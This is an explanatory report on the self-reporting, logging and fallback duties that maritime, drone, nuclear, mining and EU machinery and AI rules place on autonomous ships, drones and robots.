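A contract can require a robot's builder to give a customer forecasts and other reports. But uncrewed ships and drones share the sea and sky with people outside these contracts, so governments have begun to add reporting requirements to safety rules.

For ships, the main rules come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary. A ship must meet it to earn the Code's safety certificate, but no treaty yet requires an owner to get one. A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, can make the Code binding under its own law.

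### Which ships the Code covers

The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, if some of their functions run autonomously or by remote control. SOLAS generally applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. Crewed ships are not exempt, so the Code can apply to autonomous navigation on a ship whose engineers still work in the engine room. The Code applies only where the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

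The Code does not cover warships, naval auxiliaries or government ships used only for non-commercial service, so a government's uncrewed research ship could be exempt too. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, which could include some survey boats. The Code does not cover underwater vehicles such as Ran at all.

### One ship leaves its operational envelope

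The Code builds on the concept of operations, a document that sets out the ship's operational envelope, including the waters, weather, traffic and radio coverage in which it may operate. The document also describes how people and software divide the work, and lists the ship's fallback states and the conditions for entering each one.

In an invented example, an uncrewed coastal container ship may navigate by itself in visibility of at least 1 nautical mile if both its radars work, or at least 3 miles if only one does. At 14:00, one radar fails when visibility is 5 miles. The ship is still within its envelope, so it can carry on in what the Code calls a degraded state. It alerts the remote operations centre on shore that it no longer has a backup radar.

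At 14:40 fog cuts visibility to 2.8 miles. The ship has left its envelope and must enter a fallback state. In this case it slows down, leaves the shipping lane and holds its position in a waiting area. Under IMO's Code, the ship must be able to notify its operators while it enters the fallback state and while it remains there. The fallback has to keep the ship from harming people, other ships and the environment until it can return to normal operation.

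If another vessel occupies the waiting area, the ship may be unable to complete its fallback. The Code lists this failure as a separate alert because the ship is then outside its envelope without the protection of a fallback state. The operators use a contingency plan, such as anchoring or calling a tug.

The table lists these stages of the ship's operation in order. The last column gives examples of what a complete record would contain, since the Code does not list individual entries.

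| Stage | Sent to the operations centre | Shown to the operator | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radar fails | An alert about the lost backup | The consequences and the information needed to choose an action | The fault and the software's response |
| Visibility falls below the limit | An alert that the ship needs to enter a fallback state | That conditions are outside the envelope | The visibility readings and the decision to leave the lane |
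| The ship holds its position | Notice that it has entered the fallback state and is still in it | The condition of its equipment, the state of the link and who has control | Movements, alerts and any commands from shore |
| The fallback fails | A separate alert | What the master needs to take control | The same data, protected so that investigators can retrieve it after an accident |

The sequence depends on a person or system detecting that the ship has crossed the limit. Each autonomous system must be able to detect whether it is within its own design limits, and remote operators must be able to know when conditions leave the ship's envelope. Both checks matter in the example because the remaining radar works as designed and the cameras may still work in 2.8 miles of visibility, but the combination is outside the envelope. A builder who checked each system separately could miss this.

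### What the operator must see

An alert must give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. "Visibility 2.8 miles, limit 3 with one radar, moving to waiting area" would meet this requirement, while "navigation fault 17" would not. Where practicable, the system should raise only one alert for each situation and keep high-priority alerts to a minimum. Other workstations may display the alert, but only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence it from those workstations.

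The ship's master must receive alerts at all times. Every ship under the Code has a human master, who may be at an operations centre but must be on board if anyone else is. Only one master can be responsible at any moment. The ship's reports therefore always have a named person as their final recipient, unlike those of many robots described so far.

When one centre supervises several ships, its screens must group alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. IMO's Code also classes an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm. A satellite failure that sent five ships into their fallback states at once would count, and an operator who could manage one such ship might not manage five. For this reason, the Code lists adding a second ship to a centre approved for one as an example of a change that may require a new review.

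Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over, but the Code does not specify how much time is ample. If the container ship and an oncoming ship are each moving at 12 knots, they approach at 24 knots. Using only its cameras, the container ship would detect the other ship at 2.8 miles, seven minutes before they met. An operator who needed five minutes to understand the situation would have two minutes left to decide what to do and turn a large ship. The builder would have to show the flag state that two minutes is enough.

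### When the alert cannot get through

A ship that loses its link can enter a fallback state but can't report that it has done so. To deal with this, IMO's Code requires that operators can see the state of the connection on their own screens and that the owner has measures ready for when it weakens or fails, including a fallback state where necessary. It does not require a heartbeat or set a time after which the link counts as lost.

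The ship's paperwork can partly replace the missing report. A record attached to the safety certificate lists each fallback state, the conditions for entering it and what the ship will then do. If the container ship were meant to go to the nearest waiting area and hold position there after losing its link, its operators would know where to look for it but not whether it had arrived.

The Code requires the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure, which is meant to make a complete loss rare. If capacity does fall, the most important data must be sent first. The builder chooses the ranking, which must be set out in advance in the concept of operations.

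If intruders break into an operations centre, the ship must be able to cut that centre off and enter a fallback state until a secure centre, or someone on board, takes control. The systems must also check that data comes from an authorised source and has not changed in transit, though these checks would not reveal a falsified position signal.

### What the ship must store

The logs must be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's complete operation, including remote control and automated decisions. The IMO requires them to be kept for at least 30 days. The ship must protect the data it holds during an accident and keep it retrievable afterwards. The flag state and accident investigators can ask for the data.

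On a 40-day passage, a ship that kept only the minimum 30 days of records would overwrite the first ten days before it arrived. The Code does not specify whether a complete record must include video. If it must, storing 30 days of records could require a lot of memory.

SOLAS already requires larger cargo ships to carry a voyage data recorder, the maritime version of an aircraft's flight recorder. The Code extends this requirement to every ship it covers. The performance standard the Code cites requires at least 48 hours of data in a fixed capsule, the same in a second capsule that floats free if the ship sinks, and 30 days on a recorder inside the ship.

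A conventional recorder also captures voices on the bridge. On an uncrewed ship, the important conversation takes place on shore, so the operations centre must keep the data it uses, sends and receives in tamper-proof storage. Investigators then have to match the centre's records with the ship's. If the centre logged a command at 14:42:03 and the ship logged its arrival at 14:42:10, the seven seconds could be a delay in the link or a difference between the clocks. The Code sets no limit of its own on how far the clocks may differ.

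### Transparency without a test

The rules cover transparency in much less detail than logging. A one-sentence provision requires transparency in the design of systems and their decision-making. Another requires software to be transparent and explainable throughout its life and for all its decisions, so that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed. Operators must also be able to interpret the software's output, check its behaviour and override it.

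These provisions concern what staff understand about the system in general, which they could learn from training and documents. They do not require the ship to answer a question such as "why did you turn to port?" The text supports two readings when the software relies on a neural network. A builder could argue that it is enough for staff to understand how engineers trained and tested the network, even though nobody can explain a particular turn. A strict flag state could reply that "all decision-making processes" includes that turn.

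The levels in IEEE 7001 are easier to test than IMO's Code, which calls only for logs in "an appropriate format" and does not mention reasons for decisions. A ship could therefore satisfy the Code with logs in the builder's own format and still reach no higher than level 2 on the IEEE scale for investigators.

### What the flag state decides

The Code sets few figures, so it leaves many details to the flag state. The flag state agrees the criteria for judging the ship and decides whether the connection is good enough, including its delay and reliability. It also decides how far the training and watchkeeping rules for seafarers apply to people in an operations centre. The general test is that the ship should be as safe as a conventional one.

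The flag state can also waive whole chapters in the third part of the Code, including those on connectivity and remote operations, depending on what the ship does. The second part, which includes the provisions on fallback states, alerts, logging and transparency, applies in every case, though a flag state may accept a different approval process from the one described there.

Two flag states could therefore approve the same ship on different terms. The record attached to the certificate lists every authorised departure from the normal rules, so some of these differences are visible. The record does not oblige a coastal state to agree with those departures. In its resolution, IMO urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of these ships if the governments are satisfied with the ships' compliance and any extra measures needed. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new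 International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the entry of these ships into coastal states' waters is one of the points where the Code has to fit the law of the sea.

The flag state may also learn little about how the ship performs in service. The Code does not require an owner to report each use of a fallback state. Inspectors examine operational records as appropriate at annual surveys, and investigators can request logs, but a ship could enter a fallback state every week without its flag state learning of it until the next survey.

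### How class rules compare

Classification societies are private bodies that write technical rules for ships and check that ships comply. Owners accept these rules by contract, although insurers and flag states usually expect them to. A flag state can authorise a society to issue the Code's certificates, so the same inspectors may check a ship against both the Code and the society's own rules.

DNV, a Norwegian classification society, published a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018, eight years before the Code. The guideline's "minimum risk condition" is much like a fallback state. Since 2025 DNV has also offered class notations, which are labels on a ship's class certificate. They show which functions the software handles, such as navigation or engineering, how much it does by itself, and whether people control the ship from on board or from elsewhere. The Code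 has no such scale, so a reader has to work through the record attached to each ship's certificate, which gives more detail but makes ships harder to compare.

Class rules can also be more specific about logs than IMO's Code. DNV and the other large societies apply a common requirement called UR E27 to the computers on new ships. It lists the security events that a computer must log, including changes to its configuration and loss of communication. The Code refers to UR E27 in a footnote, but its own logging provisions list no events. Because UR E27 deals with cyber security, an investigator could learn from its log when the link failed, but not why the ship then changed course.

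### The road to a binding code

IMO plans to replace the voluntary Code with a mandatory one. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives a timetable of drafting in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. A new chapter of SOLAS would probably make the Code binding on countries that are party to the treaty.

Before then, IMO wants evidence from ships in service, which it will gather in an "experience-building phase". The *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee agreed in May 2026 to establish this phase. The committee left the framework, which will determine what information to collect and how, for its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) lists that session for mid-December, so the framework was still undecided early that month.

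Japan had already suggested a standard form with three categories of feedback, and South Korea had proposed three stages modelled on IMO's earlier work on ships' ballast water. One Sea, an industry association, wanted standardised data and strict deadlines so that the mandatory code would not be late. Some delegations disagreed, arguing that the quality of the rules should come before the 2030 target. Others wanted the phase to take account of developing countries that lack the staff to oversee such ships.

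One view in IMO's report, directly relevant to self-reporting, is that the Code does not yet deal adequately with connectivity and that IMO needs an analysis of how much traffic the networks can carry. Another delegation thought there was too little experience of operations centres to treat one as an extension of a ship's bridge. The experience-building phase could address both concerns if owners had to report how often links failed, how often ships entered a fallback state and how long operators took to respond. IMO could use those figures, but not general opinions alone, to decide whether "ample time" needs a number.

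### What a drone must broadcast

People on the ground often can't see a drone's operator and may not know whose drone it is. Remote ID rules therefore require the drone to broadcast its identity and position to anyone nearby with a suitable receiver. The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country* quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) official who compares Remote ID to a digital licence plate.

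The US rule is binding and covers most drones. A drone with built-in Remote ID must broadcast these details at least once a second, from take-off until it shuts down:

- a serial number or a temporary session number
- its position, altitude and velocity
- the position and altitude of its control station
- the time, and whether it has an emergency

The drone broadcasts an identification number, its location and the location of its controls over radio frequencies that ordinary phones can receive, typically Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. A bystander with an app can see both locations, but not the owner's name. The FAA can match the number to its registration records for the police.

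The rule also requires the position to be no more than one second old when the drone sends it. A receiver's information could therefore be two seconds old just before the next message arrives. By then, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would have moved 30 metres. A position with that much error is accurate enough to tell whose drone it is but a poor basis for avoiding a collision.

Remote ID is unusual among self-reports because the flight depends on it. The drone must test the broadcast before take-off and be unable to take off if the test fails. If the broadcast stops in flight, the operator must land as soon as practicable. Owners of older drones can attach a separate broadcast module, but they must then keep the drone in sight. The module sends the take-off point instead of the control station's position.

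The European Union has a similar binding rule. Drones there must also broadcast the operator's registration number, and the broadcast must include the remote pilot's position or, if that is unavailable, the take-off point. In airspace that a country has designated as "U-space", where digital services manage drone traffic, drones must also share their identity and position over a network so that authorised users can follow them from farther away. The FAA proposed a network system in 2019 but dropped it from its final rule.

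### When a drone loses its link

A drone that loses contact with its operator usually hovers, lands or flies back to a chosen point. A drone flying straight back could hit a tower if the operator set the return height too low.

Part 107, the main US rule for small commercial drones, prescribes none of these responses. The pilot must check before the flight that the control link works, and must make sure the drone will pose no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. The EU puts more of the duty on manufacturers. Several of its standard drone classes must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight with less danger to others.

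A bystander cannot learn from Remote ID what a drone with a lost link will do next. Air traffic controllers can get a little more information from larger drones that carry a transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. In the United States, such a drone can signal a lost link by sending the code 7400. Controllers still need its lost-link plan beforehand to know where it will go, just as a ship's operators need the list of fallback states.

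### What drone operators must tell the regulator

Under Part 107, an operator must report an accident to the FAA within ten days if it causes a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. This provision does not require operators to report a lost link that causes none of these harms, but the FAA can add reporting conditions when it grants an operator special permission.

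EU law gives organisations and individuals 72 hours to report the safety occurrences it covers. For drones that need no certificate or declaration, they must report an occurrence only if someone died or was seriously injured, or if it involved a crewed aircraft. Both systems therefore collect most of their information from flights that ended badly. Regulators may never hear about the many lost links that ended in a safe landing, even though these would show how well the fallbacks work.

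### Flying beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 requires US operators to get an individual waiver to fly a small drone beyond their sight. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes these waivers as few and complex to obtain. The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. It would shift the main responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation, which would have to run its own systems for safety management, maintenance and oversight.

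The FAA's Part 108 rule was not yet law in early December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. Congress had given the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication on 7 August 2025 to issue the final rule, so the deadline was 7 December 2026. The FAA had missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year.

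The proposal would also change what other aircraft have to report. Drones now give way to crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances, though not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A drone can avoid an aircraft much more easily if the aircraft broadcasts its position. But the rule would add a burden for pilots of older aircraft without broadcasting equipment, and a pilot may be unable to see a small drone in time to give way.

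In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions. Ryan also notes that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule could open up emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, but that its success depends on sound safety architecture.

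The EU's lowest-risk category of drone flights generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Most flights beyond sight fall into the "specific" category, where the operator either obtains an authorisation based on a risk assessment or declares that the flight will follow a standard scenario. The risk assessment must consider what happens if the drone leaves its planned area, so it can lead to a lost-link procedure suited to the place. As with the flag states, the result depends partly on which national authority does the assessing.

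### Reporting to operators and to strangers

IMO's Code is chiefly about keeping a ship's own operators informed, while Remote ID is meant to inform people who have no connection with the drone.

| | Ships under the MASS Code | Drones in the US and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary until a planned mandatory code in 2032 | Binding |
| Reports to the operator | Detailed duties on alerts, fallback states and the link | Less detailed, and mostly left to the operator or manufacturer |
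| Reports to strangers | Mostly from older shipping rules | Identity and position by Remote ID |
| Records for investigators | At least 30 days, including automated decisions | No general duty to carry an accident recorder |
| Reports to the regulator | Logs on request and records at surveys | Certain accidents and other occurrences within a set time |

Existing navigation rules still apply under the Code, and they require most of the ships it covers to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while it is moving. Separate rules require ships on international voyages to send their position to their flag state, normally every six hours. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Brief* (2026) reports that IMO's committee introduced a newer radio data system as an alternative to AIS at the same session that adopted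 the Code.

Neither the Code nor the basic AIS message requires a signal that nobody is on board. The lowest of IEEE 7001's levels for the public calls for a system to identify itself as autonomous, so an uncrewed ship could comply fully with IMO's Code and still fall short of that level. If the crew of a fishing boat knew a ship was uncrewed, they might keep a greater distance and would not waste time looking for someone on the bridge. But thieves could also use the signal to pick out a ship with no crew to stop them.

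The fishing crew can call the ship by radio, because the Code requires remote operators to be able to communicate through the ship. Someone who sees a drone overhead can't contact its operator this way. Remote ID gives them the location of the controls, which helps if the operator is nearby. If the operator is 200 kilometres away, the bystander has little more than an identification number to give the police.

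## What do the rules for nuclear sites, mines and other dangerous workplaces require?

One organisation controls a nuclear store or a mine and decides who may enter, so strangers rarely come across a robot there. The rules for these workplaces put most of the responsibility on that organisation or on the robot's manufacturer. In Britain, a company that runs a nuclear site has to argue that its robot is safe, and the reports the company needs depend on that argument. EU law instead specifies records that certain machines must be able to keep.

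### Arguing that a robot is safe

A company needs a licence to run a British nuclear site, and the licence comes with binding conditions. Most of them set a goal and leave the details to the company, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its inspection guide to condition 14, on safety documentation. None of the conditions lists the messages a robot must send.

The company must instead write a safety case showing that each risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the company has taken every precaution that is reasonable for that risk. Following established good practice is normally enough. The company weighs costs against benefits only where no such practice fits.

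In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis describe how a company makes a safety case for a robot. The company identifies the hazards specific to the robot, its task and its location, at every stage of the robot's life. A manufacturer's general analysis of the robot is not enough. The company then compares ways to reduce each risk and justifies its choice. It must support its safety claims with evidence both that the developers followed a sound process and that independent checks found the finished software acceptable.

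A robot's self-report becomes part of the safety case when a safety claim relies on it. If a company claims that an operator will stop the robot before it hits a waste drum, the company has to show that a warning will reach the operator in time. If a fixed barrier keeps the robot away from the drums, the safety case may not depend on the warning. Two companies could therefore use the same robot and need quite different reports from it.

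### The records a nuclear site must keep

Condition 25 comes closer to listing the records required. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, it requires the company to ensure that "adequate records are made of the operation, inspection and maintenance" of any plant that may affect safety. The company must also record the amount and location of all radioactive material on the site, so a robot that moves waste would have to supply some of that information.

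Inspectors look for operational logs, checks of safety-related readings, maintenance results and records of how the plant was configured. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells them to make sure the records are enough to work out the plant's earlier condition. For a robot, this could mean recording its software version, speed limit and any sensor out of use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation notes that one reason for keeping operational records under condition 6 is to help accident investigators.

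The word "adequate" lets the company choose how often the robot records its state and whether it records its reasons. The conditions can be much more exact. If nuclear material is stolen, lost or abandoned, condition 5 requires the company to preserve the record for 50 years.

### What the 2021 white paper recommends

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* offers more detail. Luckcuck, Fisher and Dennis wrote it with three ONR staff. It has no legal force, but a company could cite it as a source of good practice.

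The white paper treats transparency mainly as a property of the design. It says developers should choose forms of autonomy whose decisions engineers can understand and verify, and should use opaque machine learning only where necessary. It compares this choice to picking a programming language for safety-critical software. Physical tests cannot cover every situation, so examining how the robot decides is a valuable second source of evidence.

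When developers need an opaque component, the white paper pairs it with a simpler monitor. This monitor should check the component's output before it reaches the motors. The monitor may also need its own hardware, so that one electronic fault can't disable both it and the component.

The white paper recommends several kinds of monitoring during operation. The examples in the second column are illustrations.

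| What the robot monitors | Example of a problem | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it still meets its requirements | It exceeds its speed limit | It enters a safe state, reports to a responsible person or logs the failure |
| The condition of its hardware | A motor vibrates more each week | Staff replace the part before it fails, or the robot changes its plans |
| The output of unpredictable software | A neural network proposes a route too close to a drum | The monitor enforces the limit |
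| Whether its map is still correct | Someone has moved a drum | It updates the map, or alerts a person if it cannot |

The first row joins three responses with "or", so a robot that stopped without telling anyone would still follow the recommendation. The company has to decide whether stopping is enough, based on the hazard. In a radioactive store, a robot that stopped without reporting it could remain exposed until its electronics failed, and someone might then have to fetch it.

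Operators should also understand the limits on the robot's behaviour well enough to notice when it breaks them. They can then detect faults that the monitor misses, if they can see what the robot is doing.

The white paper also recommends keeping remote control as a backup in case the autonomous software fails. The communication link then becomes part of the safety argument, and the company has to show that the link is safe enough. A company planning to rely on remote control would have to treat a weak signal behind a shielding wall as a safety problem.

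Logging also raises privacy concerns. A record of when an operator overrode the robot can help an investigator, but a manager could also use it to judge the operator. The white paper accepts logging but calls for informed consent from the people being logged and proof that the logging has not become surveillance. Condition 25 still requires adequate records, so a company can't switch off the log just because an operator objects.

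### Two ways to stop a robot in a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis worked through a safety case for an imaginary robot that surveys a spent nuclear fuel pond more than 10 metres deep, concentrating on the danger of the robot hitting the pond's structure or contents. They estimated that a collision would expose someone to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation, and considered their approach suitable for hazards of up to 20 millisieverts.

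The first method surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The switch works no matter how the robot's software malfunctions, and it is simple enough that engineers can calculate its reliability. But it can only stop the robot, even when steering away would be better.

The second method lets the robot avoid the obstacle. A neural network detects obstacles in camera images, while another type of sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar, checks for them separately. If either detects one, a rule-based program chooses how to respond. Engineers can use model checking to examine the program's possible behaviour. Anderson and Dennis knew of no tool that could also check the actual code against time limits, so a timer would have to monitor the program as it runs. If the robot responded too late, the timer would trigger a complete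 stop, as in the first method.

Neither method includes a message to the operator or a log, but each depends on assumptions that can be tested only with a report or a record. For example, the whiskers must not trip too often, because frequent use would wear out the parts and might tempt operators to ignore or disable them. If the safety case assumes one stop a month and a log shows one a week, the assumption is wrong even if every stop worked perfectly, and the company needs to find out why the robot keeps hitting things.

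The second method can hide a broken sensor. Suppose each sensor misses one obstacle in 100, and their misses are independent. Both would miss the same obstacle once in 10,000. If the lidar failed, the robot would be 100 times as likely to miss an obstacle, but an operator might not notice for weeks because the robot would still avoid most obstacles by camera.

The lidar's failure would matter even more to the safety case. Anderson and Dennis think it is currently impossible to make a safety claim for the neural network, so the safety case can rely only on the lidar. The robot should therefore report any disagreement between the two, every late response and every intervention by the timer.

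A company could use the first method now. The second needs better tools, because the existing software for checking such programs is academic and relies on Java. A safety-critical robot would preferably use a language and operating system designed for safety-critical systems.

### What the British, American and Canadian regulators agree on

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out shared principles. The disclaimer says the paper is neither requirements nor guidance. If one country approved a system, the other two would not have to accept it.

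The paper sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. The hardest cases combine high autonomy with serious consequences, because people may not have time to check the system's output before it takes effect. In those cases, either the system has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage.

For systems that people supervise, the regulators list questions that a developer should answer:

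- How does the AI monitor itself, and how do people monitor it?
- How does the AI or a person recognise that a human needs to step in?
- How does control pass to that person, and when can the AI have it back?

A robot's interface may need to show how uncertain the AI is and raise an alarm when the AI's performance becomes questionable. The regulators explain that reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and usually spot a wrong reading by comparing instruments. Operators can't check many AI systems this way, and if they also grow complacent, they become a poor backup to the AI.

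The three regulators also acknowledge that nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. A company can still use such a component if simpler equipment limits its outputs or if a failure would do little harm. The regulators give the example of a machine that replaces workers at a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling hazardous material. The benefit of a lower radiation dose to workers may far outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box.

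### Newer guidance and trials

In a seven-month project with other regulators and nuclear companies, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tested what a safety case for AI might look like. ONR's report, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), covers using AI to inspect images of welds and to sort radioactive waste. The participants built mock safety cases around three claims: the company has defined the system's requirements well enough, the system meets them at first, and it will keep meeting them.

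The last claim depends most on reports from the working system. A change in the data an AI receives can alter its behaviour even if nobody changes the software. The company therefore has to monitor the system in use and decide which changes are serious enough to require new tests. Users also need clear information about what the AI is doing, what its limits are and when to intervene.

The participants found no fundamental reason why the two uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is weak evidence about mobile robots, because neither use involved one and the report is not a formal regulatory position. ONR also concludes that its goal-setting approach suits new technology better than detailed rules do, but it was assessing its own system.

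*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study for ONR, found that the regulator's safety principles were strong but that the accompanying guidance needed to be interpreted for AI. More recent research, summarised in the sandbox report, still found no suitable way to assure AI where its failure would have significant consequences.

Trials on nuclear sites have so far provided more evidence about remote working than about autonomy. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority announced that in March 2025 an operator outside the Sellafield nuclear site controlled a four-legged Spot robot inside it, using live video and a secure network. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*, from Sellafield Ltd, describes a trial in which a four-legged robot carried a tool for wiping surfaces to test them for contamination. Staff at the site take hundreds of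 these swabs a day. People can use a swab result only if they know where and when the robot took the swab, so the robot would have to report its location and the time.

### Driverless machines in mines

Mine operators have much more experience with large autonomous machines than nuclear operators do. ISO 17757, a voluntary international standard last revised in 2019, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous mining and earth-moving machines and the networks and control rooms they depend on. It starts from a risk assessment, as a nuclear safety case does, but it also covers particular kinds of information that people need from the machines.

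A worker walking towards a parked truck needs to know its mode, meaning whether a person is driving it or software could start it at any moment. Coloured lights on the outside of the truck usually show this, so the worker can tell even without a radio or screen.

The control room needs an accurate and recent position for the machine, because the software there uses it to keep vehicles apart. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres every second, so a position that is five seconds old could be wrong by about 70 metres.

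The same calculation applies to a lost link. The truck normally stops when it loses contact. If it waits five seconds for the signal to return, it will travel those 70 metres plus its full braking distance before it stops. A shorter wait would make it stop for brief gaps in coverage. A stopped truck is also a hazard if it blocks a haul road just beyond a bend, and the control room has only its last reported position.

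Western Australia published a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, in 2015. It gives mine operators practical advice on issues such as who may enter an autonomous area, how machines change mode and what happens when communications fail. A court can take the code into account when deciding whether a mine met its legal duties, although the code itself is not law.

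Under the state's work health and safety legislation, which has applied to mines since 2022, a mine must notify the regulator immediately of a death, a serious injury or a dangerous incident. It must keep a record of the notification for at least five years and leave the scene undisturbed until an inspector arrives or gives permission. If a robot loses its communications link but stops safely, the event would probably go unreported, as with drones.

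People near an autonomous machine need to know its plans as well as its mode. In August 2014, a driverless haul truck at a mine turned at an intersection and collided with a water cart that had a driver on board. In its report, the state regulator found that the driver had not been aware of the truck's assigned path, and criticised how the mine managed changes to the roads in the control system. A mode light could have shown the driver that the truck was autonomous, but not that it was about to turn.

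### What EU machinery law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is binding and replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). It covers mobile robots and most mining machines, and places duties on their manufacturers. It excludes machines for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety there, and it does not apply in Great Britain.

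The safety requirements of the EU Machinery Regulation are in Annex III. Section 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant, to have a function that lets a supervisor receive information from it remotely. The supervisor need not watch all the time. When the function is active, the information must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must warn of any present or impending danger that requires the supervisor to step in.

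The supervisor can use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

This suits a warehouse or a quarry with good radio coverage. It would seriously hinder a robot that had to work for hours behind thick concrete, and it would rule out a vehicle like Ran if the Regulation applied to one. A manufacturer could use the words "where relevant" to argue that a machine needs a different arrangement.

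Other sections of the Annex name specific records. Section 1.1.9 requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Section 1.2.1 adds two logs with fixed retention periods:

- **Interventions and software versions.** The machine must enable a log of data about interventions and of the safety software uploaded after sale. The log must remain available "for five years after such upload".
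- **Safety decisions.** Some control systems have "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and work with varying levels of autonomy. They must enable the recording of data on the "safety-related decision-making process" of safety software, and the data must be kept for one year after collection.

Manufacturers may disagree about which robots need the second log. A network that keeps learning in use clearly changes its own behaviour, but one that stopped learning before sale does not change in the same way. The section also does not specify what data a decision record must contain, so one manufacturer might store "path clear" while another stores the sensor readings that led to that conclusion.

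The only legal purpose of both logs is to show a national authority, after a "reasoned request", that the machine conforms to the Annex. Section 1.2.1 therefore gives no right of access to the operator, an injured worker or a safety researcher, though other laws or a contract may.

### How the AI Act's logging rules apply

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or because it has one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as being a safety component in the supply of electricity.

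Article 12 requires these systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must record events that help people identify risks, track the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The Article sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people by their bodies or faces, so a robot's manufacturer has to work out its own list.

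Article 13 covers what the maker must tell the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must describe its capabilities and limitations, the human oversight it needs and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs. Most of this information is about the system in general, so a manual can supply much of it.

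Article 19 requires makers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, so who has to keep the logs depends partly on where they are stored.

Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A robot is more likely to fall into the second group. During the negotiations, lawmakers debated whether machinery should follow the AI Act directly or only through machinery law. A manufacturer should therefore check the amended Act before assuming that Articles 12, 13 and 19 apply to its robot.

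The two laws' retention periods differ enough to affect an investigation. Suppose both laws apply to a robot that receives new safety software on 1 March 2029 and has an accident on 1 June 2029.

| Record | Minimum period | Earliest date it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act event log | Six months | 1 December 2029 |
| Safety decisions under the Machinery Regulation | One year after collection | 1 June 2030 |
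| Software versions under the Machinery Regulation | Five years after upload | 1 March 2034 |

An authority that opened its inquiry in July 2030 could learn which software the robot was running but might have no record of what the software decided. The retention periods are minimums, so an operator can prevent this by preserving every log as soon as an accident happens.

### What each kind of duty catches and misses

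The same fault would have different consequences under a duty to make a safety case than under a duty to keep specified records. Suppose radiation slowly makes a robot's lidar less sensitive, until the robot fails to detect a drum and hits it.

A company writing a safety case might foresee that the lidar could lose sensitivity. It would then have to show how it would detect the loss, perhaps by having the robot measure a fixed target each morning and report the result, so that staff could replace the lidar before it caused an accident. The safety case can also take account of the particular store, its radiation levels and the time an operator needs to respond, none of which a general list of records could cover.

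But if nobody thinks of the fault, the safety case will contain no test for it and no reason to record the lidar's performance. This is a particular concern with AI because, according to the ONR sandbox report, AI can fail less predictably than traditional software, and people find it harder to define in advance what the system should do. The safety case also depends on the skill of those who write and review it, and ONR found that the nuclear sector had limited specialist knowledge of AI.

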